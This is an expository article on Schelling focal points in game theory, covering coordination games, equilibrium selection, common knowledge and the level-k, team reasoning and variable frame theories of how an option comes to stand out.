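# Schelling points and how a publicly announced strategy becomes focal

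## Coordination games and the choice between equally good plans

A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people choose because each expects the others to expect it. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. They have not agreed on a place to meet and cannot contact each other.

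The husband can never finish predicting where his wife will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and that depends on where he predicts she will go. He needs a place where she expects him to expect her. Schelling still thought the couple had a good chance of meeting, because each may think of a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. The place needs no special merit. The lost-and-found desk, the main entrance or the coffee bar would work, as long as both people go to the same one.

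In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) give language, currency and the side of the road people drive on as examples of arrangements that depend on coordination, which they describe as making arbitrary choices that benefit everyone involved. Driving on either the left or the right works, as long as everyone uses the same side.

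### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a course of action open to a player. Each combination of strategies, one from every player, gives each player a payoff, which is a number representing what that player gets. In the games below, the players choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices.

Schelling's simplest puzzle makes a convenient first case. Two people each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same one. If the prize is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth nothing, the game looks like this, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

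| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game: the players gain only by choosing the same option, and they do not care which one it is.

The standard tool for analysing such a table is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Holt and Roth (2004) describe an "announcement test" for it in *The Nash equilibrium*. If all the players announce their strategies at the same moment and nobody then wants to reconsider, the strategies form an equilibrium.

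Both players naming heads passes the test because, when player 2 names heads, player 1 gets 1 from heads and 0 from tails, and the same holds with the players swapped. Both naming tails passes for the same reason. If one names heads and the other tails, each would want to switch after hearing the other, so the mismatches fail. Nash also allowed mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random. These add one more equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin. Heads and tails do equally well against a coin-tosser, so neither player can improve on tossing, but they match only half the time.

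So the game has two equilibria in which the players are sure of the prize, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to prefer either. Nash had proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, but not that it has only one. He noted that different equilibria may be worth different amounts to the players, except in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the matching game, the two equilibria are worth the same, and swapping "heads" and "tails" throughout the table leaves it unchanged.

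Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why having several equilibria matters so much to game theory. The usual argument for Nash equilibrium is that if players all believed any other forecast of their behaviour, at least one of them would have a reason to act differently, and the forecast would be wrong. This argument gives a single prediction when a game has one equilibrium, but when there are several it rules none of them out, so a player who follows it still does not know what to do.

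Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will name heads with probability *q*. Naming heads then wins with probability *q* and naming tails wins with probability 1 − *q*, so heads is the better choice whenever *q* exceeds one half. Thinking one option is even slightly more likely is therefore enough to determine her best choice. If she thinks both are equally likely, she can only guess. Two people who pick independently and at random among *n* options match with probability 1/*n*, so a couple choosing this way among four floors of a store would pick the same floor one time in four. Schelling's respondents matched far more often than chance on puzzles of this kind.

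### When the matches are not worth the same

In real coordination problems, people are seldom as indifferent between the options as they are between heads and tails. Schelling added a conflict of interest to the heads-or-tails puzzle by changing the prizes. If both players name heads, player 1 gets $3 and player 2 gets $2. If both name tails, player 1 gets $2 and player 2 gets $3.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
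|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | $3, $2 | $0, $0 |
| **Player 1: tails** | $0, $0 | $2, $3 |

Both matches are still equilibria, since $2 is better than nothing, but the players now prefer different ones. If each insists on their favourite, player 1 names heads, player 2 names tails, and both get nothing. Schelling calculated that if both choose at random, they match half the time and expect $1.25 each, which is less than the $2 either player gets from the match they like less.

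This game also has a mixed equilibrium, and it is even worse. Player 1 names heads three times in five and player 2 names heads twice in five, so each leans towards the match they prefer. They match 48 per cent of the time and expect $1.20 each. A player who gives way and takes the $2 therefore does better than one in the mixed equilibrium. Schelling concluded that the need to agree overrides the disagreement about terms, so when both players can see which match is coming, the one who likes it less should still go along with it. Experiments can test whether people do so when real money is at stake.

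In another variant the players agree about which match is better and may still miss it. The stag hunt gets its name from a story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch smaller game alone. In Myerson's version two people meet, and each decides whether to approach the other in a friendly or an aggressive way:

| | Player 2: friendly | Player 2: aggressive |
|---|---|---|
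| **Player 1: friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1: aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

If one player is friendly, the other earns 50 by being friendly and 40 by being aggressive. If one player is aggressive, the other earns nothing by being friendly and 20 by being aggressive. Each player does best by matching the other, so it is an equilibrium for both to be friendly or for both to be aggressive, though both earn less when they are aggressive.

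Sensible people may not go for the 50, because a friendly player gets nothing if the other is aggressive, while an aggressive player gets at least 20 whatever the other does. If player 1 believes that player 2 will be friendly with probability *q*, friendliness is worth 50*q* on average and aggression is worth 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 2/3, and aggression is better when *q* is lower. At even odds, for instance, friendliness is worth 25 and aggression 30. If both players are friendly with probability exactly 2/3, neither can gain by changing, so this is the game's mixed equilibrium.

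Game theorists call the friendly equilibrium payoff dominant because it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. They call the aggressive one risk dominant because it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. When one match is better for both players and every mismatch pays nothing, there is no such tension, and the game is called hi-lo. For example, the two matches might be worth 10 and 11 to each player.

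### Labels, salience and focal points

If payoffs cannot guide the players in the matching game, they must rely on something else, most obviously the features that a payoff table leaves out. A label is a name, position, colour or other feature of an option that does not affect payoffs. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, build labels into the formal description of the game, so that each strategy carries one label and both players know the full set. In their example, two players see a picture of a pie with one red slice and the rest white, and must choose the same slice without communicating. In the purely cooperative version, matching on red pays the same as matching on white, so a theorist who looks only at payoffs would see no difference between the red slice and the others, though most people looking at the picture would.

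The red slice is salient, meaning that it stands out from the alternatives. Gilbert's *Rationality and Salience* quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who described a salient option as one that is unique in some conspicuous respect. Lewis added that the option need not be uniquely good and could be "uniquely bad", so a broken escalator could serve as a meeting place.

Uniqueness also matters for a practical reason. Schelling pointed out that a couple separated in a store cannot rely on meeting at the lost-and-found if the store has several. Similarly, houses may be the most noticeable features on a map, but if there are three similar ones, two people who each head for "a house" have only a one-in-three chance of meeting. What is prominent also depends on the person. Schelling thought ordinary people lost on a circular plain might well head for the centre, but only someone trained in mathematics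 would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregularly shaped one.

Schelling concluded from such cases that most situations provide some clue that can anchor a person's guess about "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do". He called such a clue a focal point. It may come from analogy, precedent, symmetry or accident, and finding it "may depend on imagination more than on logic". He also acknowledged that the answers are arbitrary, in that a solution is correct if enough people think it is.

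An option can be salient without being focal. A red slice may stand out, but it becomes focal only when each player expects the other to choose by colour. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* argues that salience may belong in a psychological account of why people succeed, but that it only makes one combination of choices conspicuous. A player still needs a reason to do her own part in that combination, and answering "because it is salient" would be circular.

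A focal point also differs from an equilibrium, although people who settle on a focal point are often playing an equilibrium. Equilibria depend on incentives, so anyone with the payoff table can work them out without knowing who the players are, but finding a focal point requires knowing something about the players, because it depends on their expectations. In the store with four floors, there are four equilibria in which a couple meet, one for each floor, and these are the same for every couple. But if both spouses love cappuccino, and each knows that the other does, the coffee bar may be focal for them but not for other couples.

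Myerson illustrates this separation with two imaginary islands, where people meet in pairs every day to play the stag hunt above. Everyone on one island expects friendliness and earns 50, while everyone on the other expects aggression and earns 20. The game is the same on both islands, and the inhabitants are equally rational. Yet a person on the poorer island who behaved as people do on the richer one would earn 0 instead of 20. She cannot fix the situation alone, because everyone's expectations of each other sustain it. Myerson concludes that only someone whom the islanders accept as a leader or authority, and who can point to a better equilibrium, can change those expectations.

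The condition that the better plan be an equilibrium rules out some plans that would benefit everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a plan to cooperate fails the announcement test. Players in experiments often cooperate to some extent anyway, as Holt and Roth report, but this cooperation tends to be unstable, and making the plan more conspicuous does not reduce the temptation to defect. In the games of this section, by contrast, a plan to match is self-enforcing because each player wants to follow it if she expects the others to, but the players lack that expectation.

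### Mutual and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates how much players must know about each other before they can rely on each other to choose the same plan. In its example, Robert hopes to meet his wife Liz on the second floor of a store. He should go there only if he is confident enough that she will, and she will go only if she is confident enough that he will. He must therefore be confident that she is confident he will go, she must be confident of the same about him, and so on at each higher level.

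A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, and common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The encyclopedia gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. If every student has heard this privately, the delay is mutual knowledge, but each student may think she is the only one who has heard. Then one of them says aloud that the instructor told him about the delay. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the delay is now common knowledge because each student knows that the others know, knows that they know she knows, and so on.

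People can all notice a salient event without knowing that others have noticed it. De Freitas and colleagues describe the residents of an apartment building who each peer through a crack in the drapes and see somebody vandalising the courtyard, but don't know that any other resident has seen it. To become common knowledge, an event has to be publicly salient, which means that people can see both the event and that others are seeing it.

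In the matching table, a player who thinks the other is slightly more likely to name heads than tails already has reason enough to name heads. De Freitas and colleagues' claim that common knowledge is necessary for coordination therefore seems too strong for any single choice. In the stag hunt, a player needs two-thirds confidence that the other will hunt stag, and other payoffs could raise that figure. Common knowledge that everyone will follow a given equilibrium would certainly be enough, as the encyclopedia says of Robert and Liz. People can coordinate with less, but how much less depends on what they would lose by a mistake.

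This leaves two questions. When people cannot communicate, how does one option become the one that each person expects the others to expect? And when somebody publicly names an option, what does that change if every payoff stays the same?

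## Why people reasoning separately seldom arrive at the same strategy

Players who try to work out the right answer to the heads-or-tails game alone have the same problem as the couple lost in the store, who could never finish predicting each other. Suppose player 1 starts with a hunch that player 2 leans towards heads. She concludes that she should name heads, that he will foresee this and name heads too, and that heads was therefore right. The same steps would have confirmed a hunch about tails, and adding more steps would not change either result. If she starts with no hunch, she never reaches an answer.

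In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does, so a rational player defects whatever she believes about the other. In the matching game, each option is the best reply to some belief that a rational person could hold, so assuming that both players are rational, and that both know it, rules out none of the options. Some theorists stop the regress after a few steps, as in level-k reasoning, where a player assumes that the others think one step less far than she does. They still have to specify how the least thoughtful player chooses.

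### Equal options and the odds of a match

Swapping "heads" and "tails" leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a player who reasons only from payoffs can turn any argument for heads into an equally good argument for tails. The same is true of any number of options that differ only in name. A cleverer player will notice this sooner but still can't choose between the options from payoffs alone.

The chance of a match is easy to calculate if people choose independently. Let each player take option 1 with probability *p*₁, option 2 with probability *p*₂, and so on up to option *m*. Both take option 1 with probability *p*₁ × *p*₁, both take option 2 with probability *p*₂ × *p*₂, and only one of these things can happen at once. So the chance of a match is the sum of the squares:

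*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₘ²

If all *m* options are equally likely, this comes to *m* × (1/*m*)², or 1/*m*, which is the lowest value the sum can take. Any preference the players share raises it. With five equally likely options, they match 20 per cent of the time. If both choose the same option with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.1, they match 40 per cent of the time. But if they favour different options this strongly, they match only 15 per cent of the time, less often than if they chose uniformly at random. In *Focal Points*, Janssen (1997) describes the coordination index, a measure that experimenters base on the same idea. It is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer.

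For *n* people, the squares become *n*th powers. If all *m* options are equally likely, the chance that everyone chooses the same one is *m* × (1/*m*)ⁿ, or *m* to the power 1 − *n*. Suppose four analysts study a problem separately, find five plans that are equally easy to defend, and each recommend one. All four will agree once in 125 times. At least two will recommend the same plan about 81 per cent of the time, but at least three will do so only about 14 per cent of the time. Even if the same plan was each analyst's choice with probability 0.6, all four would agree only 13 per cent of the time.

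In 1975 the philosopher David Gauthier tried to escape the symmetry by letting players choose between methods of picking an option. In his example, which Janssen retells, two people want to meet at one of two London stations, Marylebone or St Pancras, and a meeting is worth 5 to each. One of them is travelling from Leicester, and St Pancras stands out because more trains from there go to it. Gauthier supposed that each person either seeks the salient station or ignores salience and picks at random. If both seek the salient station, they meet and each gets 5. If either picks at random, they meet half the time and each gets 2.5 on average, so seeking salience seems to be the only sensible choice.

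Margaret Gilbert objected that anyone who can think of seeking the salient station can also think of seeking the non-salient one. If both people seek the non-salient station, they meet at Marylebone and also get 5, so the two policies are tied, just as the two stations were.

When players prefer different equilibria, a solution that treats them alike can waste much of what they could have gained. In an example from Myerson, two people are close to a valuable object, and each either claims it or defers. He suggests payoffs of 99 for a lone claimant, 0 for anyone who defers, and a loss of 1 for each person if both claim and fight. There are two equilibria in which one person claims and the other defers, but the payoffs don't determine who should defer. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each claims with probability 99 per cent. A claimant then loses 1 ninety-nine times in a hundred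 and wins 99 once, for an average of zero.

In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa thought it "inevitable that we both lose" in a similar conflict, because each player would have equivalent reasons for insisting. Schelling disagreed. He thought the players should look for any difference between their positions that both could see, and use it to settle the conflict. A clue that treated both alike would be fairer, but they could not use it to choose which way to coordinate.

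### When good principles conflict

Players can reason from unequal payoffs. In Myerson's stag hunt, a player can expect to do better by being friendly only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the other will be friendly too. Being friendly gains her 10 if the other is friendly (50 instead of 40) but loses her 20 if the other is not (0 instead of 20).

The same two numbers make the aggressive equilibrium risk dominant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, the game theorists who defined payoff dominance and risk dominance, considered what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. They multiplied the two players' losses and called the equilibrium with the larger product risk dominant. Here each player would lose 10 by leaving the friendly equilibrium and 20 by leaving the aggressive one, so the products are 100 and 400.

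Two careful people can therefore analyse this game correctly and still choose different strategies. One reasons that both can see that 50 is the best result, so neither has a reason to aim lower. The other reasons that nobody can be sure what a stranger will do, and that aggression does better if the stranger is equally likely to choose either strategy. The friendly player then gets nothing and the aggressive one gets 40. They would have matched if both had used the same principle, whichever it was. But even a player who is convinced by payoff dominance has to be two-thirds sure that the other player will act on it, so the regress starts again over which principle each expects the other to use.

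Large groups make this harder. Suppose ten people play for the same payoffs and one aggressive person spoils the result for the friendly ones. Each player has to be two-thirds sure that all nine others will be friendly. If she treats their choices as independent, she needs to be about 96 per cent sure of each.

Payoff dominance is the principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Colman and Bacharach (2007) find it intuitively compelling but point out that nobody had justified it from the standard assumptions about rationality. They explain its appeal by the Stackelberg heuristic, a habit of thought in which players assume that the other player will anticipate their thinking. In the stag hunt, a player who thinks this way is friendly because she expects friendliness to meet with friendliness and earn 50, and aggression to meet with aggression and earn 20.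 This may well describe how people think, but the players choose at the same moment, so her choice cannot cause his, and rationality alone does not justify her assumption.

Aiming for the highest payoff can also conflict with aiming for whatever is unique. Schelling describes a game with four possible matches, three worth 10 to each player and one worth 9. The labels are scrambled separately for each player, so the players cannot tell the 10s apart. If both aim for a 10, they match one time in three and expect about 3.33 each. They do better to aim for the 9, because there is only one, so if both choose it they are sure to match and get 9 each.

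A unique match is not always the better target, though. In another of Schelling's games, two matches are worth 3 each and one is worth 1. Guessing between the 3s gives 1.5 on average, which is more than a certain 1. In general, if there are *k* best matches that the players cannot tell apart, each worth *b*, a unique match is the better target only if it is worth more than *b*/*k*.

### Making a precedent by chance

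Players who meet repeatedly can also use their shared history to coordinate. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies players with identical preferences who repeatedly face the same coordination game and are unsure how their partners will respond to its several equilibria. In some of its examples, the players use precedents as focal points, first to achieve coordination and then to maintain it.

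They also considered players who have no shared labels. For example, two people might sit in separate rooms, each with a panel of unmarked buttons in a different arrangement. They win if they press corresponding buttons, and after each round both can see which buttons corresponded. Neither can aim for "the left button", because the left button in one room may correspond to the right button in the other. Until something has happened to distinguish the buttons, a player can only press one at random.

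With two buttons, the players have a 1 in 2 chance of matching in each round. After a miss, they would miss again if both stayed or if both switched, so they have to keep choosing at random. They need two rounds on average, and the chance that they still haven't matched after five is 1 in 32. Once they match, both know which button worked and can press it again.

With three buttons, players can be certain of matching by the second round, which they can't be with two. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes the strategy Haller and Crawford proposed for this case. If the players match in the first round, which happens one time in three, they repeat their choices. If they miss, each player rules out the button he pressed and the button that would have matched his partner's. That leaves the same button for both, and they press it in the second round. This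 doesn't work with four buttons, because a miss leaves two unused buttons and no way to tell them apart.

Haller and Crawford give examples in which players sometimes accept a lower payoff in the early rounds to try to create a useful precedent. They do this by using a dominated strategy, meaning one that gives a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the partner does. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey later model two players searching for compatible technology platforms. They predict that players will stay where they are while they are optimistic enough about being compatible. Otherwise, players choose at random whether to switch, and are more likely to do so when they are more pessimistic or when switching costs are lower.

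Goyal and Janssen doubt that rationality is enough to turn a match into a precedent. Once two players with two buttons have matched, they will match again if both repeat their choices or both switch, and they could keep switching every round. The two plans are equally good, so one player may repeat while the other switches. Janssen notes that this objection doesn't apply to the three-button game, because the button that worked is then unique, while the other two are still indistinguishable.

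Even a longer run of matches does not settle what to choose next, because any finite record fits endlessly many patterns. Goyal and Janssen show this by adapting a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls the two options "top" and "bottom". The other calls them "tottom" and "bop", where "tottom" means top until a certain date and bottom afterwards, and "bop" means the reverse. After the date passes, each player repeats what they see as the same choice, their choices no longer match, and each accuses the other of having changed. Nobody talks like this, but the example shows that a precedent helps only people who already agree on what counts as continuing in the same way.

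Players who learn statistically from each other's past choices also need something in common at the start. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who begin with beliefs about each other's strategy for the whole repeated game, and revise them correctly, will eventually predict each other's play, provided that their initial beliefs did not rule out what the others actually do. Goyal and Janssen describe a player whose beliefs fail this condition. Her partner always chooses right, but she is certain that he will switch to left at some point. With suitable starting probabilities, she thinks in every round that left is now the more likely choice, so the two never match. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players can learn to coordinate only if they already share some convention, such as one about which strategies are too strange to consider.

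Their argument concerns what rationality can guarantee, and people may manage well without a guarantee. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) suggests that they sometimes do. The experiment produced evidence of optimal learning when players had limited information and the task required limited thinking. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks hindered learning, and players did not always use the optimal strategy even when there was only one.

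### Harsanyi, Selten and Schelling on payoffs alone

Most of these difficulties would disappear if all players used the same theory and it selected one equilibrium in every game. Harsanyi spent decades looking for such a theory, and his disagreement with Schelling about it began with bargaining. Harsanyi held that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to concede more than he himself would in the same position, so two people in identical positions should divide the gains equally.

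Schelling imagined two people who can have $100 if they agree how to divide it. They readily settle on $80 for A and $20 for B, and he asked what would be wrong with that. B expected A to insist on $80, A knew this, and both were right. Perhaps they had both seen "A $80, B $20" on a blackboard. An observer could call them irrational only by defining rationality to include equal division. There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent that leave both people something, so the two need a way to single one out. Schelling agreed that equal division is often a good way to do this, but he saw it as one clue among several, and finding out which works best in a given situation takes observation.

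Myerson traces Harsanyi's interest in games without binding agreements to a 1961 footnote, where Harsanyi answered Schelling's criticism by promising to extend his theory to such games. The result was *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which Harsanyi wrote with Selten. They wanted a natural rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. When payoff dominance and risk dominance conflicted, they gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects friendliness in the stag hunt.

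There are good reasons to look for a rule that selects one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. The usual argument for Nash equilibrium yields a prediction only where there is a single equilibrium, and such a rule would extend it to every game. Renaming the options seems a poor reason for a rational person to change her mind, so payoffs are the natural basis for the rule. Strangers could also use it without sharing a language, customs or history. Myerson compares Harsanyi and Selten's aim to that of Thomas Hobbes, and describes their work as an attempt at a neutral political theory based on a new kind of natural law.

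In the plain matching game, a rule that depends only on payoffs has to treat heads and tails alike, so the only equilibrium it can select is the one in which both players toss a coin, and they match half the time. Two people who assume that heads comes first can do better by both choosing it. Schelling thought that people who follow a theory of rational play should do at least as well as they could without it, so the theory should not require them to ignore details that would help them both.

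His other reply, from 1960, applies even when the payoffs differ. As Myerson puts it, any theorist can regard his own selection theory as self-enforcing once people generally accept it. If everybody accepts Harsanyi and Selten's theory, a player in the stag hunt can count on the other to be friendly and should be friendly too. But if everybody accepted a theory that always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, it would be just as rational to be aggressive. Either theory works because people accept it and know that the others do, and a person analysing the game alone cannot bring that about.

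Later work in the field supports Schelling to some extent. Harsanyi came to prefer risk dominance to payoff dominance. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and from this estimated a theoretical probability for every equilibrium. The solution is the equilibrium with the highest probability, if there is only one. So a player who had studied the 1988 book and one who had studied the 1995 paper would fail to match in the stag hunt. Other theorists have proposed further selection theories, and these generally give different solutions in stag hunts with more than two players.

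Still, some self-enforcing theories are better than others. In a hi-lo game with matches worth 10 and 11, a theory that selected the 10 would also be self-enforcing, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept it. Payoffs therefore limit which rules people could plausibly settle on. Myerson's worry about always selecting the best equilibrium is different. He argues that economists who built that rule into their methods could no longer describe societies stuck in a bad equilibrium. He also remarks that people might see a theorist who urged them to follow a selection theory as trying to lead them, since coordinating people's expectations is a basic function of political leadership.

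### When separate analysis is enough

People reasoning separately can reach the same strategy when the game has only one equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does. If all the players reason correctly and expect each other to do so, there is only one prediction they can all hold.

Having several equilibria does no harm if players lose nothing by aiming for different ones. In one of Schelling's games, each player has two good strategies, and all four combinations of these give both players a payoff of 3, so they don't need to coordinate. Coordination becomes a problem when players who aim for different equilibria get nothing.

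People reasoning separately also have a good chance of choosing the same strategy when one equilibrium is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. Suppose that an aggressive player who meets a friendly one in the stag hunt earns 10 instead of 40. Being friendly then earns 40 more than being aggressive against a friendly player, and still earns 20 less against an aggressive one, so it is the better choice whenever the other player is friendly with probability above one-third. A cautious player who assumes even odds and an ambitious player who hopes for 50 would both choose it. Likewise, in the hi-lo game, aiming for the match worth 11 is better for anyone who thinks the other player will do so with probability above 10/21, or about 48 per cent.

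Real players do not always choose the strategy that the payoffs favor. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes an experiment on a two-player, two-strategy game in which one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant. Only half of the subjects chose the strategy belonging to that equilibrium, and the experimenters proposed a modified version of risk dominance to explain why.

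## How an option comes to stand out without communication

Schelling's respondents matched far more often than payoffs alone would allow, so they must have been using the labels, and theorists disagree about how.

One game is enough to compare the theories. Two players in separate rooms see the same ten wooden blocks, laid out in a different order for each player. Two are pyramids and eight are cubes, and one cube has a small ink mark. The players win a prize if both choose the same block. Everyone notices the shapes, but some people don't notice the ink mark. The game theorist Michael Bacharach invented a similar game, which Janssen describes with colours and wood grain instead of shapes and ink.

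If both players choose at random from all ten blocks, they match one time in ten. If both choose at random between the two pyramids, they match half the time. If both choose the marked cube, they always match, but they can do this only if both have noticed the mark.

### Schelling's search for a clue

Schelling thought that players in such a game look for a clue that each expects the other to recognise. The pyramids are the most prominent blocks, but there are two of them, so players who both decide to choose a pyramid may still choose different ones. The marked cube is less prominent but unique, so a player who is confident that her partner has seen the mark should prefer the cube.

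When Schelling tested maps on which people had to find each other, they tended to choose a feature that appeared only once. They tended to go to the crossroads if the map had one crossroads and many houses, and most went to the house if it had one house and many crossroads. On one map with a single house, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one.

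Uniqueness also explains why people trying to pick the same number often choose 1. When Schelling asked people to pick a positive number, their answers included 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. When they had to pick the same number as everyone else, two-fifths chose 1, making it the most common answer. He explained that there are too many favourite numbers and no good way to choose among them. A player who looks instead for a rule with an unambiguous answer may notice that 1 is the smallest positive whole number.

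A unique feature might even help strangers who share no culture to coordinate. Schelling cites the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, who asked in 1959 which radio frequency to search for signals from other planets. They proposed 1,420 megacycles, the frequency at which neutral hydrogen emits radio waves, because every observer in the universe must know it.

Precedent and analogy can also single out an option. A strike settlement often sets a pattern that later negotiators follow almost by default, and Schelling thought such precedents had far more influence than their logical importance justified. The way people describe a problem suggests analogies, so a committee dividing costs will think of different formulas depending on whether its instructions call the shares "dues" or "taxes".

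A clue can also be obscured by other clues. Schelling told pairs of people that one had an income of $100 and the other $150, and that each had to propose a share of a $25 tax bill without consulting the other. Most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most proposed an equal split. He compared the extra facts to noise that drowned out the subtler signal. Similarly, the ink mark would be little help if every cube had its own mark.

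Schelling thought that poets might do better at these games than logicians, and he offered no formula for finding the clue. His account is therefore easy to apply after the event and hard to test beforehand. The economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, whose work Janssen describes, warned that an explanation based on salience may only rationalise whatever people chose. Later theories try to specify the steps by which people find the clue.

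### Level-k reasoning

Level-k theorists begin with a level-0 player, who picks whatever comes to mind without thinking about her partner. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden draw a similar distinction. An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to her mind first, and secondary salience if she chooses it because she expects it to come to her partner's mind first.

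Suppose everyone has noticed the ink mark. Among level-0 players, 25 per cent pick each pyramid, 15 per cent pick the marked cube, and 5 per cent pick each of the seven plain cubes. A level-1 player would match a level-0 partner 25 per cent of the time with either pyramid and 15 per cent of the time with the marked cube, so she picks one of the two pyramids at random, having no reason to prefer either. A level-2 player expects this, so he also chooses a pyramid, which matches half the time, while the marked cube never does. Players at every higher level choose a pyramid for the same reason.

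If the marked cube had been the most popular block among level-0 players, everyone at the higher levels would have chosen it and matched every time. More thought therefore strengthens whatever lead an option already has, even if another option would have been better for the players. The theory requires only that players have a roughly correct idea of what comes to other people's minds, not that they reach any elaborate agreement.

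John Maynard Keynes described a similar problem in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference. Each reader must anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and Keynes believed some people went several degrees further. Schelling quoted the passage to disagree with it, because he thought Keynes had exactly the right problem but a quite different solution from his own. Schelling's players look for a rule that would lead all of them to the same answer, rather than starting from anyone's taste in faces or numbers.

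### Team reasoning

Team reasoning makes that search for a rule more explicit. The economist Robert Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, illustrates team reasoning with a hi-lo game played by two footballers. Player A can pass left or right, and player B can run left or right to meet the ball. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 per cent chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise.

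The day before a match, the coach of two players, A and B, tells them both to go right. A asks why he should, since going right is good for him only if B does too. The coach points out that B is in the room as well. A replies that the coach hasn't given B a reason either. A is asking "What should I do, given what B will do?", which has no definite answer until he knows what B will do. The coach is answering "What should we do?", which has an obvious answer.

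A team reasoner works out how well the players would do under each rule that both could follow, then does her part in the best one. If both players have noticed the ink mark, and each knows that the other has, the rule "choose any block" gives a 10 per cent chance of a match, "choose a cube" gives 12.5 per cent, "choose a pyramid" gives 50 per cent, and "choose the marked cube" makes a match certain. Janssen reports Sugden's argument that if one rule is best, each player will discover it alone and can be sure that the other will too.

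The method works only if one rule is better than all the others. If another cube had a chipped corner that everyone noticed, the mark and the chip would be equally good, and the players would need another way to choose between them.

### Variable frame theory

Players cannot follow a rule about a mark that they have not seen. Bacharach's variable frame theory accounts for this with the idea of a frame, the set of attributes a player has in mind when she thinks about the options. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) write in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* that players play rationally, but perception and other non-rational characteristics determine which game they play. If one of eight cubes has an ink mark, a player who has missed the mark cannot deliberately choose or avoid that cube.

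The availability of an attribute is the probability that it comes to a player's mind. In the block game, shape has an availability of 1 and the mark has an availability of *v*, which is less than 1. The analysis then needs these assumptions:

- A player who has noticed the mark thinks that her partner has noticed it with probability *v*, and knows what people who miss it will do.
- A player chooses at random among blocks that she cannot tell apart by any attribute in her frame.
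- Among the equilibria that her frame lets her consider, each player does her part in the one with the best chance of a match. This is a version of the principle of coordination, which Gauthier used in his railway example.

A player who has missed the mark does best to choose a pyramid. If players who have noticed it all choose a pyramid too, they match half the time, because every partner chooses a pyramid. If they all choose the marked cube instead, they match whenever their partner has also noticed the mark, which happens with probability *v*. The marked cube is therefore the better choice if *v* is greater than one half. If four in five players notice the mark, choosing the marked cube raises the chance of a match from 50 to 80 per cent, but if only three in ten notice it, the chance falls to 30 per cent.

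A player who considered only her own best reply would use a different threshold. If she expects anyone who has noticed the mark to choose the marked cube, she can win with a pyramid only if her partner has missed the mark and picks the same pyramid, which has probability (1 − *v*)/2. The marked cube is therefore her best reply whenever *v* is greater than one third. When *v* is between one third and one half, choosing the marked cube is an equilibrium among the people who notice the mark, but they would do better if they all ignored it.

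Players who could agree on a rule before seeing the blocks would be more cautious. If each chose the marked cube when she noticed the mark and a pyramid when she did not, and if they noticed it independently, their chance of matching would be

*v*² + (1 − *v*)²/2

This is greater than one half only if *v* is greater than two thirds. A player who has already seen the mark no longer has to allow for the chance that she will miss it.

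The same comparison applies to other numbers of blocks. If everyone notices a class of *k* similar options, choosing from it gives a 1/*k* chance of a match. If people notice a class of *m* options with probability *v*, choosing from it gives a *v*/*m* chance, which is better when *v* is greater than *m*/*k*. With three pyramids instead of two, choosing the marked block is better if people notice the mark with a probability above one third. Bacharach and Bernasconi's experiment supported most of the theory's claims, including this trade-off between the size of a class and the chance that the partner has noticed it.

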